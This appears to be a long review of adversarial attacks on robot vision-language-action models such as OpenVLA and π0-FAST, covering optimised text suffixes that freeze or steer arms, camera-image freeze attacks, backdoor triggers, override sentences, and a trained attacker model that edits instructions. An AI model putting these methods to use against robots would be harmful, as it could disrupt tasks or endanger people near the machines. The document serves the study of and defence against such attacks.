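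Puthumanaillam and colleagues illustrate the gap with the task of putting a bowl on a plate. The arm must reach for the bowl, grasp it, lift it, move it to the plate, align it and let go, and each phase needs different actions. A suffix that keeps producing one fixed action can't do this, but it can still do damage. The largest sideways step in the earlier example was 3 cm, so ten repetitions would move the gripper 30 cm in under two seconds. That is enough to sweep a glass off a table, though the attacker would be relying on where objects happened to be.

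One fixed suffix could in principle produce a whole sequence of actions, because the model combines it with a new image at each step and can give a different answer each time. The attacker would then need a target that changes with the image, which makes the search harder. In late 2025, Li and colleagues called attacks that drive a VLA through a long, precise sequence of actions "largely unexplored". They planted a backdoor in the training data rather than using a suffix, reasoning that training can teach the model new behaviour. Their triggers produced the chosen sequence 58.4% of the time on average across three models in simulation. This attack requires tampering with the data before training, so the result doesn't show what an optimised suffix could achieve.

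### Holding the target as the picture changes

A suffix that produces the target action for only one OpenVLA step, about a sixth of a second, achieves little. In Puthumanaillam and colleagues' experiments, OpenVLA produced one action per query and the simulator executed it before the next query, so a 200-step episode took 200 separate queries, each with a new image.

If a suffix produces the target action on 99% of images and the steps are independent, the chance that it works for 200 steps in a row, about 33 seconds, is 0.99²⁰⁰, or 13%. The chance falls below 50% after 69 steps, or less than 12 seconds. A success rate of 99.9% per step would raise the 200-step figure to 82%. Even 99% is demanding, because all seven tokens have to match the target. If their errors were also independent, each token would have to match on 99.86% of images.

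An attack has fewer chances to fail when the model executes several actions per query. In the same experiments, π0-FAST executed ten actions per query, so 200 movements took 20 queries. If the attack had a 99% chance of holding on each query, it would have an 82% chance of holding for all 20. But each query has to produce the right tokens for ten movements at once, so 99% may be harder to reach.

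Real steps are not independent, and the error can go either way. If the target keeps the arm still, each image is almost a copy of the last, and a suffix that works on the first picture will probably work on the two-hundredth. Imagine that a suffix holds throughout in 80% of scenes and fails immediately in the other 20%. Its hold rate is 80% at the first step and still 80% at the last, whereas the independence formula predicts practically zero. RoboGCG's static rate on OpenVLA looks more like this pattern. To keep the arm still throughout 79% of trials with independent steps, the attack would need to succeed on about 99.9% of images, if a trial lasted 200 steps. It's more plausible that some scenes held from start to finish and others failed early. (A static trial also doesn't need the exact target tokens every time, since neighbouring bins can leave the arm nearly still.)

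If the target moves the arm, the hold rate may fall as the camera images become less like the one used in the search, so 13% could be too optimistic. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) argue similarly in *FreezeVLA* that doctored camera images which cause wrong movements often shift the viewpoint and so cancel their own effect.

An unbroken run is also more than many attackers need. With a 99% hold rate, the model outputs the target at 198 of 200 steps on average. The suffix stays in the instruction after a miss, so the model may output the target again at the next image. Two misses hardly matter if the aim is to push the arm to the left, but a miss that opens the gripper over a hard floor matters a great deal. An early miss can also be worse than a late one because it alters every later image.

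To make a suffix hold for longer, an attacker can optimise it over several images instead of one. The search then minimises the average loss

L̄(s) = (1/N) × [L(s, image₁) + … + L(s, image_N)]

Li, Yin and colleagues write the attack as an average over observations. A search on a single image can settle on a suffix that depends on an incidental detail of that image, such as a shadow or the exact position of the gripper. Such a suffix scores worse on the average if it fails on other images. Zou and colleagues did the same with harmful requests, and the suffix they optimised for 25 requests also worked on new ones. Averaging requires N runs of the model for each candidate, one for each observation, instead of a single run.

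In *FreezeVLA*, Wang and colleagues also minimised the negative log-probability of target action tokens, but they altered the image instead of the instruction. Images optimised against a single instruction froze OpenVLA in 17.0% of tests with unseen instructions, averaged over the four LIBERO suites. Optimising against several instructions raised the figure to 92.0%. The gain was smaller on SpatialVLA, from 20.1% to 49.0%, and on their third model, from 2.5% to 25.4%. Optimising a text suffix against several images would probably help too, but perhaps not as much, because an attacker can adjust thousands of pixels by small amounts, whereas a short suffix has only a few tokens and none can be adjusted slightly.

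Puthumanaillam and colleagues point out that images collected in advance for the search come from the wrong distribution, because the images that matter are those the candidate prompt itself produces. This hardly matters for a target that keeps the arm still, where images of typical starting positions should be enough. But for a target that drives the arm to the left, the search needs images in which the arm is already too far left, and recordings of successful tasks contain few of those. An attacker would have to run candidate suffixes in a simulator or on a robot to get them.

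### From one model to another

Pang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation*, group RoboGCG with attacks that require the victim's parameters and action space, and conclude that such attacks are useless against a closed system. *When Alignment Fails* describes a way around this restriction, in which the attacker optimises a prompt on one model and then uses it on another. The two accounts are compatible, because the search always needs some model's weights, and an attack on a closed robot then depends on how much that model has in common with the robot's.

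Other work gives some reason to expect text suffixes to transfer between models in the same family. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) used GCG on 16 models from the Prismatic suite, the line of vision-language models that OpenVLA was built on. It optimised each suffix on two models from one family and 25 harmful requests, then tested it on the other 14 models. Text suffixes are input data, and the paper argues that attacks on a model's input data can transfer where attacks on its internal representations fail.

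Those experiments targeted harmful text replies, which mean the same thing whichever model outputs them, but the meaning of an action token depends on the model. OpenVLA's bins depend on the range of movements in the training data, so if a developer fits them again for another robot, the bin that meant "no sideways movement" may now mean a few millimetres to the left. A suffix could make the second model output the same tokens and still produce the wrong movement. SpatialVLA has no equivalent tokens, since each of its three tokens covers several dimensions or the gripper. Transfer of a chosen movement is therefore most likely between closely related models, such as the versions of OpenVLA fine-tuned separately for each LIBERO suite.

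Pang and colleagues optimised small image patches on Prismatic-7B, the model that OpenVLA's developers had fine-tuned, without using OpenVLA itself. They then inserted the patches digitally into OpenVLA's camera images, which substantially lowered the robot policy's success rate. At least some weaknesses therefore survive the conversion from a vision-language model into a VLA, though the effect nearly vanished for policies whose fine-tuning had changed the shared representations a lot. An attacker who has only Prismatic-7B can disrupt the robot's task but can't use a suffix search to choose a movement, because the 256 vocabulary entries that OpenVLA later overwrote with action tokens still represent rare pieces of text in Prismatic-7B.

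## Freezing the arm in three robot models

The suffix search works much better on some robot models than on others. In November 2025, Li and colleagues ran RoboGCG on three models in LIBERO for their AttackVLA benchmark and got the static rates below. All three models use action tokens, so a shared vocabulary cannot explain the differences in their rates.

| LIBERO suite (%) | OpenVLA: still, with suffix | OpenVLA: task failed, no attack | SpatialVLA: still, with suffix | π0-FAST: still, with suffix |
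|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 81.75 | 11.6 | 9.90 | 0 |
| Spatial | 81.24 | 15.3 | 7.43 | 0 |
| Goal | 83.93 | 20.8 | 6.93 | 0 |
| Long | 69.27 | 46.3 | 3.40 | 0 |
| Average | 79.05 | 23.5 | 6.92 | 0 |

The failure rates without an attack come from *OpenVLA*. An arm that never moves can't finish a task, so without the suffix it can't have stayed still more often than the model failed. If Li and colleagues used a comparable version of the model, the suffix accounts for at least 70 of the 82 percentage points on the Object suite and at least 23 of the 69 on Long. The true share is probably much higher, because robots mostly fail while moving, by missing a grasp or dropping something.

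### Is simple binning to blame?

Li and colleagues attribute the gap to the tokenizers, writing that models with a simpler, binning-based tokenizer, such as OpenVLA, tend to be easier to attack. But SpatialVLA also sorts movements into bins. They class it as binning-based too, which is why they could run two attacks that need bins on OpenVLA and SpatialVLA but not on π0-FAST. The static rate drops by 72 points from OpenVLA to SpatialVLA and by only 7 from SpatialVLA to π0-FAST, so binning alone doesn't explain the gap, though some other difference between the tokenizers might.

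The benchmark also tested three kinds of patch placed in the camera's view to make the robot fail its task. They raised OpenVLA's failure rate to between 94% and 100%, while SpatialVLA's was between 39% and 55%. *ActionCodec* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a failure rate of about 22% for SpatialVLA without any attack. OpenVLA is therefore easy to disrupt through the camera too, which suggests that its weakness isn't specific to text. In the same benchmark, though, projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard way of altering an image by following gradients, froze SpatialVLA slightly more often than OpenVLA (20.1% against 17.0%), so simple binning didn't make OpenVLA easier to freeze with that attack.

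The length of the target fits the ranking better, because models whose output can hold more bits have lower static rates. Dong and colleagues bound the information in an action string by n × log₂ S bits, where n is the number of tokens and S is the size of the action vocabulary. OpenVLA's seven tokens have 256 options each, which gives 56 bits. According to Choi and colleagues, SpatialVLA outputs 12 tokens at a time, which cover four steps. Each step has one token for position, one for rotation and one that only opens or closes the gripper. The position and rotation tokens divide 8,192 vocabulary entries between them, so a step carries at most 12 + 12 + 1 = 25 bits and the whole string at most 100. For FAST, Dong and colleagues measured an average of 24.3 tokens per 20-step chunk on LIBERO, which is about 267 bits with a vocabulary of 2,048 entries.

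These bounds cover all movements, but holding still is unusually simple to encode. In FAST's sum of waves, a constant value needs only the flat wave. All the other coefficients are zero, and byte-pair encoding can merge long runs of zeros into a few tokens. A motionless chunk should therefore be among the shortest strings FAST can produce, perhaps not much longer than OpenVLA's seven tokens. This makes target length a weak explanation for the failure to hold the arm still on π0-FAST, though it might make other movements hard to force.

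The effect of near misses may matter more. In OpenVLA, a token that is one bin off still leaves the arm nearly motionless, but in FAST, one wrong token can change the movement in several dimensions for the whole chunk. Two almost identical movements can also have quite different FAST strings. Dong and colleagues found that neighbouring chunks shared only 19% of their tokens under FAST, against 38% to 39% under binning (with 1,000 bins per dimension, not OpenVLA's 256). If the attacker targets one exact string, making other strings more likely does little to lower the loss, even if they would leave the arm just as still.

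SpatialVLA has a similar problem for a different reason. Qu and colleagues describe each change of position by a direction (two angles) and a distance. When the distance is close to zero, the direction hardly matters, so every cell in the innermost shell of the grid means "barely move", and the shell has one cell for each combination of angles. A loss that targets only one of these cells counts all the others as misses. The innermost shell also covers a range of distances, so SpatialVLA may have no token for perfect stillness unless the software converts that range to exactly zero.

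A large action vocabulary doesn't seem to protect a model by itself. SpatialVLA has about four times as many action tokens as π0-FAST, yet the suffix worked slightly better on it. This is weak evidence because it is a single comparison between models that differ in many other ways.

The attack could also explain the result. Li and colleagues followed each method's released code and original configuration, and most of the methods had previously run only on OpenVLA. Settings and a target format that suit seven independent bins may work poorly for a compressed string. The 2023 chat-model experiments showed that the details of a search can greatly change the result. A zero on all four suites could mean that π0-FAST resists suffixes, that the search never found its target, or that the suffix worked on the image used in the search but stopped working later. Anyone who reran the experiment could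 tell these apart by recording whether each suffix produced the still action on the search image.

Li and colleagues also tested a backdoor attack, which gives some evidence that text can override the image in all three models. Poisoned training data taught each model to react to the word "carefully", and the static rate was then between 94% and 96% on every model. This shows that neither tokenizer prevents a few characters of text from controlling the arm. However, the attack changes the weights, and its target also opens the gripper, so a suitable suffix may not exist for the unmodified models.

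The two models that resisted the suffix also build on vision-language models from the same family, SpatialVLA on PaliGemma 2 and π0 on PaliGemma. OpenVLA builds on Prismatic-7B, which contains Llama 2. SpatialVLA also receives estimated depth along with the colour image. With three models and at least five differences between them, nobody can identify the tokenizer as the cause.

Dong and colleagues fitted six tokenizers, including binning and FAST, to the same 2.2-billion-parameter vision-language model and trained each version on LIBERO. They measured only task success, which ranged from 49.6% to 95.5%. Running a properly adapted suffix search on such a set of models would test Li and colleagues' explanation directly.

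### Freezing the same models through the camera

FreezeVLA, which Wang and colleagues published in September 2025, alters the camera image instead of the text. The attacker has the model's weights but doesn't know what the user will ask for, so the image has to freeze the robot whatever the instruction is. An attacker using a suffix has the reverse problem, because the same text has to work on whatever images the camera captures.

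The search alternates between two steps. It begins with a set of instructions that might fit the scene, which in the strongest version come from OpenAI's o3 model. In the first step, the program makes each instruction harder to freeze. It uses the gradient to find the most influential word, swaps in a synonym from a dictionary and keeps the swap if the model becomes less likely to freeze. In the second step, it changes the image slightly so that freezing becomes more likely under all these hardened instructions together. This is a min-max search:

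minimise over images [ maximise over rewordings ( sum of the freeze losses ) ]

The freeze loss is the usual action-token loss, with the output that stops the robot as its target. The rewordings soon stop making sense. "Put the bowl on the scale" became "put the bowl on the weighing machine" and finally "put the bowl on the see cable car". No user would type that, but an image that freezes the robot even with such an instruction is likely to work with ordinary ones too.

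| Freeze rate (%) | OpenVLA | SpatialVLA | π0-FAST or π0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise in the image | 8.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Image tuned to one instruction (PGD) | 17.0 | 20.1 | 2.5 |
| Image tuned to o3's instructions, no hardening | 93.4 | 70.1 | 49.1 |
| Full FreezeVLA | 95.4 | 73.3 | 59.8 |

The hardening step adds only two or three points on OpenVLA and SpatialVLA, and about eleven on the third model. OpenVLA also froze on 8.3% of images with random noise, and on 16.2% in the Spatial suite, so it seems prone to freezing even without a search.

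The results suggest that SpatialVLA and the third model can be frozen even though the suffix failed on them. But the two attacks also had different targets, so the results don't show that images work better than text. For these two models, Wang and colleagues' image attack targeted the end token, which normally marks the end of a string of movements. If that token comes first, the output contains no movement. The attacker then has to force only one token instead of a dozen or more, and avoids all the difficulties with compressed strings and grid cells. A suffix search aimed at the end token would be a fairer comparison, and might well do better than 6.92% and zero.

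The arm may still move when an end token leaves the output empty, because its behavior then depends on the robot's software. The software might hold the current position, repeat the last command or fill in zeros. Zeros on the model's internal scale may stand for a small steady movement, for the same reason that OpenVLA's middle bins do.

OpenVLA's freeze target is less clear. Wang and colleagues write that the model relies on a special "do nothing" token, but the OpenVLA paper describes no such token, and standing still takes six tokens for values near zero. Wang and colleagues may be using the label loosely for those six tokens. If they instead used the same token for every dimension, the arm could creep. Their test might not have revealed this, because it used images from LIBERO's validation data and measured the share that caused a "consistent paralysis state". Their 95.4% is therefore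 a share of images, whereas RoboGCG's 79.05% is a share of whole trials.

Li and colleagues' benchmark also lists results for FreezeVLA and PGD, but these aren't an independent replication. All 24 rates, which cover two attacks on three models across four suites, exactly match those in Wang and colleagues' table, and new runs would be very unlikely to produce identical numbers. The two papers also share two authors, Xingjun Ma and Yu-Gang Jiang.

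Wang and colleagues call the third model π0 and list it as having continuous action heads, while Li and colleagues report the same numbers for π0-FAST. The second label seems more likely, because the freeze attack targets an end token that cuts short a string of action tokens, and a model that produces movements as continuous values has no such string. If the model was π0, the 59.8% is not evidence of how well FAST resists attack.

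### Why a frozen arm stays frozen

Wang and colleagues chose inaction as a target partly because it keeps the camera's view fixed. A fixed view also helps a text suffix, because a deterministic policy repeats its output when it gets the same image and text again. In a simulator with greedy decoding, a suffix that freezes the arm on the first image therefore keeps it frozen until the time-out, unless something else in the scene moves.

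The loop depends on the arm staying almost still. In the earlier example with invented numbers, the centre of the bin that contains zero is about 0.02 mm from zero, so a model that kept outputting this bin would move the arm 4 mm in 200 steps. The next bin up would move it more than 4 cm, which would change the image, and the suffix might then stop working. On a real robot, camera noise and changing light would also change the image.

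Robot policies also stall without an attack. *CoachSI* (2026) describes two policies that could carry out the individual steps of long tasks but often stalled partway. With the instruction unchanged, 97% of continuations from a stalled state made no further progress within 320 steps. Replacing the instruction with one for the next step made the policies 4.6 times as likely to complete that step, but this was a gain of only 10.5 percentage points, so most stalls continued even with the more helpful instruction.

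*Exploiting Policy Idling for Dexterous Manipulation* (2025) found idling, in which a robot keeps making the same tiny movements, in 84.9% of one policy's failed episodes. The researchers considered whether the policy was repeating one poor action or switching rapidly between different ones. Actions varied about a sixth as much in idle states as in other states, which suggests repetition, as expected from the loop.

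Robot models can learn to freeze from their training data. Every demonstration in the original version of BridgeData V2, one of OpenVLA's training datasets, began with an all-zero action, and a model trained on it often froze. OpenVLA's developers fixed most of this by deleting the first step of each demonstration. For LIBERO, they deleted every near-zero action that didn't change the gripper, because OpenVLA otherwise learned to copy these actions and could "freeze indefinitely at certain states". They couldn't retrain the closed model RT-2-X, which had the same fault, so they made the robot carry out the model's second most likely action instead.

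*From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) reports the same problem on a cheap physical arm, which made no meaningful movement in 282 of 1,340 episodes. One policy failed to start in 106 of 110 episodes when its training recordings included the idle moments before the demonstrator moved. After the researchers cut those moments, it failed to start in 15 of 150. Two other policies never froze, even when trained on the uncut recordings, so the data isn't the only cause. A follow-up, *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (2026), compares the fault to the "inertia problem" in driving models, which learn that a car at rest usually stays at rest.

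A suffix that freezes OpenVLA may therefore only need to trigger something the model already tends to do. Stillness would then be an easier target than most movements, and a high static rate would be weak evidence that a suffix could force, for example, a fast swing to the left. This is a guess, but the 8.3% freeze rate under random noise supports it.

The suffix probably doesn't freeze the arm by acting as an order to stop. *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (2026) tested six model versions on missing or meaningless instructions, preceded by the words "if no task is given do not move". The robot still moved with all six. In two of them, the instruction determined which task the robot carried out but not whether it started moving. OpenVLA may respond differently, but telling a VLA not to move is an unreliable way to keep it still.

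The freeze should end when the image changes enough, for instance if someone moves an object or bumps the camera. In the follow-up study, with brighter light as the only change, one of the freezing policies started moving in 16 of 50 episodes instead of 2. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) describes an attack that uses a physical patch, meant to push the robot towards a chosen action whenever the patch is in the camera's view. That attack should stop working if something covers the patch. A suffix is harder to remove by accident, because it stays in the instruction. An arm that has started moving again could therefore freeze a second time if it reaches another view on which the suffix works.

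Random sampling would also break the loop. If the still action had a 90% chance at every step, the arm would stay still for only nine steps on average before moving. When Choi and colleagues tested sampling on LIBERO without an attack, OpenVLA's success rate stayed about the same (76.7%, compared with 75.7% under greedy decoding), but π0-FAST's fell from 91.2% to 84.3%.

### When a motionless arm is dangerous

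Wang and colleagues point out that people can easily mistake a frozen robot for one that is on standby or has finished its task. Robots spend much of their time waiting, and a still arm doesn't trigger speed, force or collision alarms. If the attacker targets the end token, the model's output is unusual only in being short. Arms that fail to start are common enough that an operator would reasonably suspect an ordinary fault and restart the robot with the same instruction, including the suffix.

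*What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (2026), a survey, classifies FreezeVLA as a denial-of-service attack. The harm from such an attack depends on what is happening around the robot. Wang and colleagues mention a halted surgical procedure, a disrupted factory process and a vehicle that stops suddenly and causes a collision. In each case, something else continues after the machine stops: the patient bleeds, parts keep arriving, or the traffic behind keeps moving. In other situations stopping is the safe response, which is why many machines have an emergency stop button. An arm with an empty gripper above a kitchen table only loses time by standing still.

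The danger of a freeze also depends on when it starts. In one task from LIBERO's Long suite, the robot has to turn on a stove and put a moka pot on it. A suffix that freezes the arm from the first image is harmless because the stove stays off, but a freeze just after the arm turns the stove on would leave a hot burner unattended. The static rate counts only trials in which the arm stays still throughout, so even the zero on π0-FAST doesn't rule out the more dangerous case, where the arm moves for a while and then stops for good.

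## How much of the damage needs an optimised suffix

Holding an arm still for a whole episode requires a fairly precise output, but making a robot fail its task requires much less precision. In November 2025, *When Alignment Fails* compared several text attacks that cause task failure. A string the researchers wrote without any search worked about as well as GCG.

The experiments used a version of OpenVLA fine-tuned for LIBERO, with five trials per task and up to 200 control steps per trial. GCG searched for text that pushed the model's output away from the correct action, without targeting a particular wrong action. Four variants of GCG could only swap in fluent words. Three other attacks added text without using gradients: a closing sentence that told the robot to disregard its instruction, a random string resembling program code, and an opening that gave the robot a hostile role.

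| Task failure rate (%) | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Average as printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 73.81 | 80.00 | 88.10 | 75.00 | 79.23 |
| GCG, vague reference | 50.00 | 83.33 | 88.10 | 75.00 | 74.11 |
| GCG, changed attribute | 33.33 | 83.33 | 54.76 | 54.17 | 56.40 |
| GCG, blurred scope | 40.48 | 43.33 | 36.71 | 50.00 | 39.88 |
| GCG, negation | 36.71 | 46.67 | 45.24 | 75.00 | 52.32 |
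| Override sentence | 69.05 | 53.33 | 88.10 | 75.00 | 71.31 |
| Random code-like suffix | 69.05 | 76.67 | 100 | 83.33 | 82.26 |
| Misleading prefix | 23.81 | 63.33 | 33.33 | 41.47 | 40.54 |

Some of the printed averages don't match their rows. The blurred-scope rates average 42.63%, but the printed figure is 39.88%. The negation rates average 50.91%, but the printed figure is 52.32%. The paper also reports 83.33% for the code-like suffix in its text and 82.26% in its table. In the ranking of attacks, these errors affect only the order of the two weakest.

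The code-like suffix scored three points higher than GCG, but the difference is probably chance, because there were apparently few trials. 73.81% is 31 out of 42, and all the Spatial and Goal rates in the table are whole numbers of 42nds except 36.71%, which is probably a misprint for 35.71%. The Object rates fit 30 trials and the Long rates fit 24, again with one likely misprint. If these counts are right, GCG broke 110 of 138 trials and the code-like suffix broke 114.

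The paper's example string combines noise with a short command to ignore everything, so it may work partly as an override. But writing it required no gradients or access to the model.

### How often the robot fails anyway

*When Alignment Fails* gives no failure rate for the same model without an attack. OpenVLA normally fails about a quarter of LIBERO trials, and Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025) report similar results in *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (25% on average and 48.1% on Long). The 200-step cap should raise these rates. *PREM* (2026) allows 220 steps on Spatial, 280 on Object, 300 on Goal and 520 on Long for a different robot policy, so a slow attempt at a Long task that would otherwise succeed could time out at 200.

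However, the researchers may have left out trials that the model fails without an attack. Five trials for each of ten tasks should give 50 per suite, not 42, 30 or 24. If the missing trials were ordinary failures, the model's normal success rate was 84% on Spatial and 48% on Long, both close to its usual scores, but 60% on Object, which is far below its usual score. The image-noise tests in the same paper also suggest that such trials were left out. Under one mild kind of noise, the model failed only 33.33% of Long trials, a lower rate than in Xu and colleagues' runs with clean images. Noise shouldn't improve performance, so the trials were probably easier than average.

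So between none and perhaps a third of GCG's failures would have happened anyway. This uncertainty doesn't affect the comparison with the code-like suffix, because both attacks were tested on the same model under the same rules.

Unoptimised controls like this are more common in work on images, where the results differ. Xu and colleagues put a patch of random noise in OpenVLA's camera view, and the failure rate rose from about 25% to 47%. An optimised patch of the same size raised it to 100%, so optimisation accounted for about 53 of the 75 extra percentage points. *UniTexture* (2026) describes an attack that repaints objects in the scene. Its two unoptimised controls are the object's original texture and a random one, both rendered with the same software as the adversarial texture.

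Even well-meant rewording does nearly as much damage to OpenVLA as GCG does. Fei and colleagues had language models rewrite LIBERO's instructions, for example describing a plate as a flat surface used for holding food. OpenVLA's success rate fell from 76.5% to 26.8% (a 73.2% failure rate). The other nine models lost 14 to 35 points, and OpenVLA is an exception to the general finding that wording matters little.

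### Why text matters most in the Goal suite

LIBERO-Goal uses the same scene for ten tasks, so the robot can identify its task only from the instruction. In the other suites, the robot can often work out the task from the layout. *LangForce* (2026) trained a policy that received no text. The policy succeeded 99.6% of the time on Object, 90.2% on Spatial and 86.0% on Long, but only 9.8% on Goal.

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, replaced the instruction with gibberish or an empty string. Their main model was OpenVLA-OFT, a successor to OpenVLA that outputs continuous values instead of action tokens. Its success rate fell to between 10% and 13% on Goal, was 61% to 64% on Spatial, and stayed between 97% and 100% on Object. A second model, π0.5, did about as badly on Goal (7% to 12%) but fell further on Object, to between 62% and 72%.

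An attacker who deletes the instruction can expect a failure rate of roughly 90% on Goal, about what GCG achieved there. This damage doesn't depend on a shared vocabulary, since it also affects a model without action tokens. It can also be harmful. When OpenVLA-OFT had no readable instruction, it fell back on one default task, either turning on the stove or putting the bowl on it.

However, missing information can't explain the Object results. In *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), a policy followed almost the same path to a bottle of salad dressing after random letters replaced its instruction. The original OpenVLA failed 76.67% of Object trials with the code-like suffix, even though the suffix left the real instruction in place. *When Alignment Fails* describes misaligned grasps, early releases and random arm movements under this attack. Unfamiliar text seems to disturb how the original OpenVLA moves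 as well as which task it chooses. OpenVLA-OFT could still grasp objects without usable text, so the weakness may be specific to the older model.

### Restricting the search to fluent words

The four fluent variants change words in the instruction itself. Each uses the gradient to find the position where a change would affect the loss most. It then collects possible replacements from words with similar embeddings, suggestions from a language model that fills in blanks, and a list for one kind of change in meaning. It keeps the replacement that raises the loss most, provided it is the same part of speech as the original.

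The variants differ in their lists. The vague-reference list replaces an object's name with "it" or "the item". The attribute list swaps colours, sizes and materials, such as red for blue. The scope-blurring list changes "left-most" to "on the left", or "all" to "some". The negation list adds words like "not" and "never", or changes "smallest" to "second smallest".

GCG normally chooses from the whole vocabulary, so a search confined to a few suitable words will usually find a weaker string. *When Alignment Fails* attributes the gap to plain GCG being more random, while the variants preserve the instruction's structure. In its tests on the Spatial suite, altered instructions that were less similar to the original also caused more failures.

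The restriction didn't always matter, though. Vague references did as well as plain GCG on Goal and Long, slightly better on Object, and much worse only on Spatial. This variant probably works because even a person might not know what to pick up once "the black bowl" has become "the one".

A robot can be counted as failing even when it obeys the altered instruction. If that instruction asks for the blue object instead of the red one, a robot that picks up the blue one has followed it, but the simulator still checks for the original task. The same applies to the override sentence and the misleading prefix. In the paper's example of negation, however, the robot couldn't find any drawer and moved at random. The failure rate doesn't distinguish this kind of failure from obedience to the altered instruction.

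### Breaking a task and choosing the movement

A robot can fail to put a bowl on a plate by closing the gripper slightly too early, reaching for the wrong bowl, dropping the right one or running out of time. Nearly any disturbance at the wrong moment is enough to cause failure, and the failure doesn't have to be the same each time. An attacker who wants one particular movement has to rule out all the others. Li and colleagues similarly consider long action sequences substantially harder to force than failure, because such sequences need precise and sustained control.

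The 79.23% for GCG is therefore not evidence that an attacker can steer OpenVLA, even though it almost equals RoboGCG's average static rate on that model. A static-rate test of the code-like suffix is missing. If that suffix rarely froze the arm, RoboGCG's result would be attributable to the search. The outcome is uncertain because OpenVLA sometimes freezes under random image noise.

Even when an attack targets a specific movement, researchers sometimes measure only whether the robot fails its task. The Targeted Manipulation Attack is an image patch meant to force particular actions, but Li and colleagues report its success as one minus the task success rate. Its 100% on OpenVLA means that the robot never finished its task, but does not show how often the arm moved as the attacker intended. The labels in the literature are no more reliable. *TRAP* (2026) lists the work of Jones and colleagues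 among untargeted attacks, although they searched for chosen action tokens. *DRIFT* (2026), which covers another patch attack, states clearly that the aim is only to raise the failure rate, not to steer the robot towards a chosen behaviour.

To show that an attacker controls a robot, an experiment has to compare what the robot did with what the attacker wanted. Static rates do this when the attacker wants the robot to stay still, and redirection rates do it when the attacker wants the robot to carry out a whole task.

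### An attacker trained to make small edits

Random code at the end of an instruction is easy to spot. In *SABER*, Wu, Shi and colleagues (March 2026) trained a small language model to do damage with less conspicuous changes. The attacker, a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, has no access to the robot model's weights or gradients. It has three kinds of editing tool. Character tools introduce typing errors, token tools replace, add or remove words, and prompt tools insert whole clauses, such as an extra condition or a request to double-check something. Each tool first helps the attacker find a place to edit and then applies the change.

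Wu and colleagues first trained the attacker on examples that GPT-5 mini had produced using the same tools, then used reinforcement learning. The robot carried out each task with the original instruction and then with the edited one. The attacker's reward was based on how much worse the second episode went, with a penalty for tool calls and edited characters. The attacker made several attempts at each task, and the training favoured the better ones. Wu and colleagues trained three attackers, one to cause task failure, one to make the robot take more steps and one to cause more violations of physical limits, such as collisions and excessive force.

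All three trained against π0.5 only, on seven tasks from each LIBERO suite. The test used the other three tasks in each suite and ran on six models: π0, π0.5, GR00T-N1.5, X-VLA, InternVLA-M1 and DeepThinkVLA.

| Average over six models | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop in success (points) | 8.9 | 8.9 | 48.9 | 15.5 | 20.6 |
| Steps compared with no attack | 1.95× | 1.44× | 2.56× | 1.15× | 1.55× |
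| Violations compared with no attack | 1.06× | 0.99× | 2.59× | 1.39× | 1.33× |

Unlike *When Alignment Fails*, the study reports the success rate without an attack, which was 93.9% and fell to 73.3% with the edits. Most of the drop came from the Goal suite, which would be expected if the edits mainly hide which task the robot should do. Each model had only 15 test episodes per suite, so one episode shifts a model's success rate on a suite by 6.7 points.

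The other two measures are harder to interpret. A failed episode usually runs until the time limit, so some of the extra steps may reflect the same failures. Longer episodes also give the robot more time to commit violations. The violation count is also very sensitive. Without any attack, the robots averaged 618 violations per episode, in episodes of about 184 steps. InternVLA-M1's count on Spatial even fell under attack, from 476 to 130.

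The attacker could change up to 200 characters and use its tools up to four times. The character limit is five times the length of the instruction "push the plate to the front of the stove". On average, the attacker trained to cause failure changed only 13 characters, while the one trained to lengthen episodes changed 122, about three times the length of that instruction.

Training made the edits smaller without making them much more harmful. On π0.5, GPT-5 mini with the same tools and no training lowered the success rate by 14.5 points, compared with 16.7 for the trained attacker, a difference of about one episode in 60. Averaged over the three aims, the trained attacker changed less than half as many characters (76 against 169). Wu and colleagues report no control with random edits of the same length. The nearest comparison is Fei and colleagues' rewording, which changed far more of the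 text and lowered π0's success rate by 33.2 points, compared with 26.7 for the trained attacker.

### What each attack requires

GCG and its fluent variants need the robot model's weights, which are public for many research models besides OpenVLA. Fei and colleagues list download links for nearly all the models they tested. The code-like suffix, the override sentence and the prefix need only the ability to add text to the instruction.

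The trained attacker falls between these two. Training it required a simulator and the outcomes of thousands of episodes with a robot model, but no access to the model's internals. Someone can train it on a public model and then use it against others. Its edits lowered success by an average of 21 points on the five models not used in training, a larger drop than on π0.5, the model used in training. However, all five had learned the same LIBERO tasks, and a company's private robot would have learned different ones.

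Image attacks have also come to need less access to their target. Xu and colleagues' patch needs only the parameters of the model's encoders, which developers often take from public models. Pang and colleagues made patches on OpenVLA's parent model that cut OpenVLA's success rate to between 35% and 41%. Patches made from recordings of a different robot worked about as well as those made from LIBERO.

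Keeping a robot's model weights private blocks a direct gradient search for a chosen action token but does little to prevent task failure. An attacker can still cause failure with edits developed on another model or, where the scene doesn't reveal the task, by making the instruction unreadable.

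## Small wording changes that redirect a whole task, 2026

Making a robot drop a bowl takes less control than making it put the bowl where the attacker chooses. In June 2026, Puthumanaillam and colleagues showed that changing a few characters of the instruction can be enough to do the latter. In their running example, adding one letter to the word "stove" in the instruction made a robot put a bowl on the plate instead of the stove.

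They start from the objection that repeating one low-level action does not complete a task with several phases. Many different movement sequences also put the bowl on the plate, so an attacker does not need to force one exact sequence to get that outcome.

They also object to scoring prompts on stored images, since the actions a prompt produces determine what the camera sees next. Even a slightly different first reach changes where the gripper appears in the next picture, what it hides and whether it is touching the bowl.

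### Which changes the attacker may make

Each candidate prompt must pass four automatic checks. It may differ from the original by at most 12 inserted, deleted or substituted characters, which is enough to add a harmless adverb at the end but not a typical GCG suffix. It must be readable, with no junk words or strings of punctuation. It may not mention the attacker's target, even as a synonym, a near-misspelling or a negation ("not the plate"). It also may not contain words of correction such as "instead" or "ignore".

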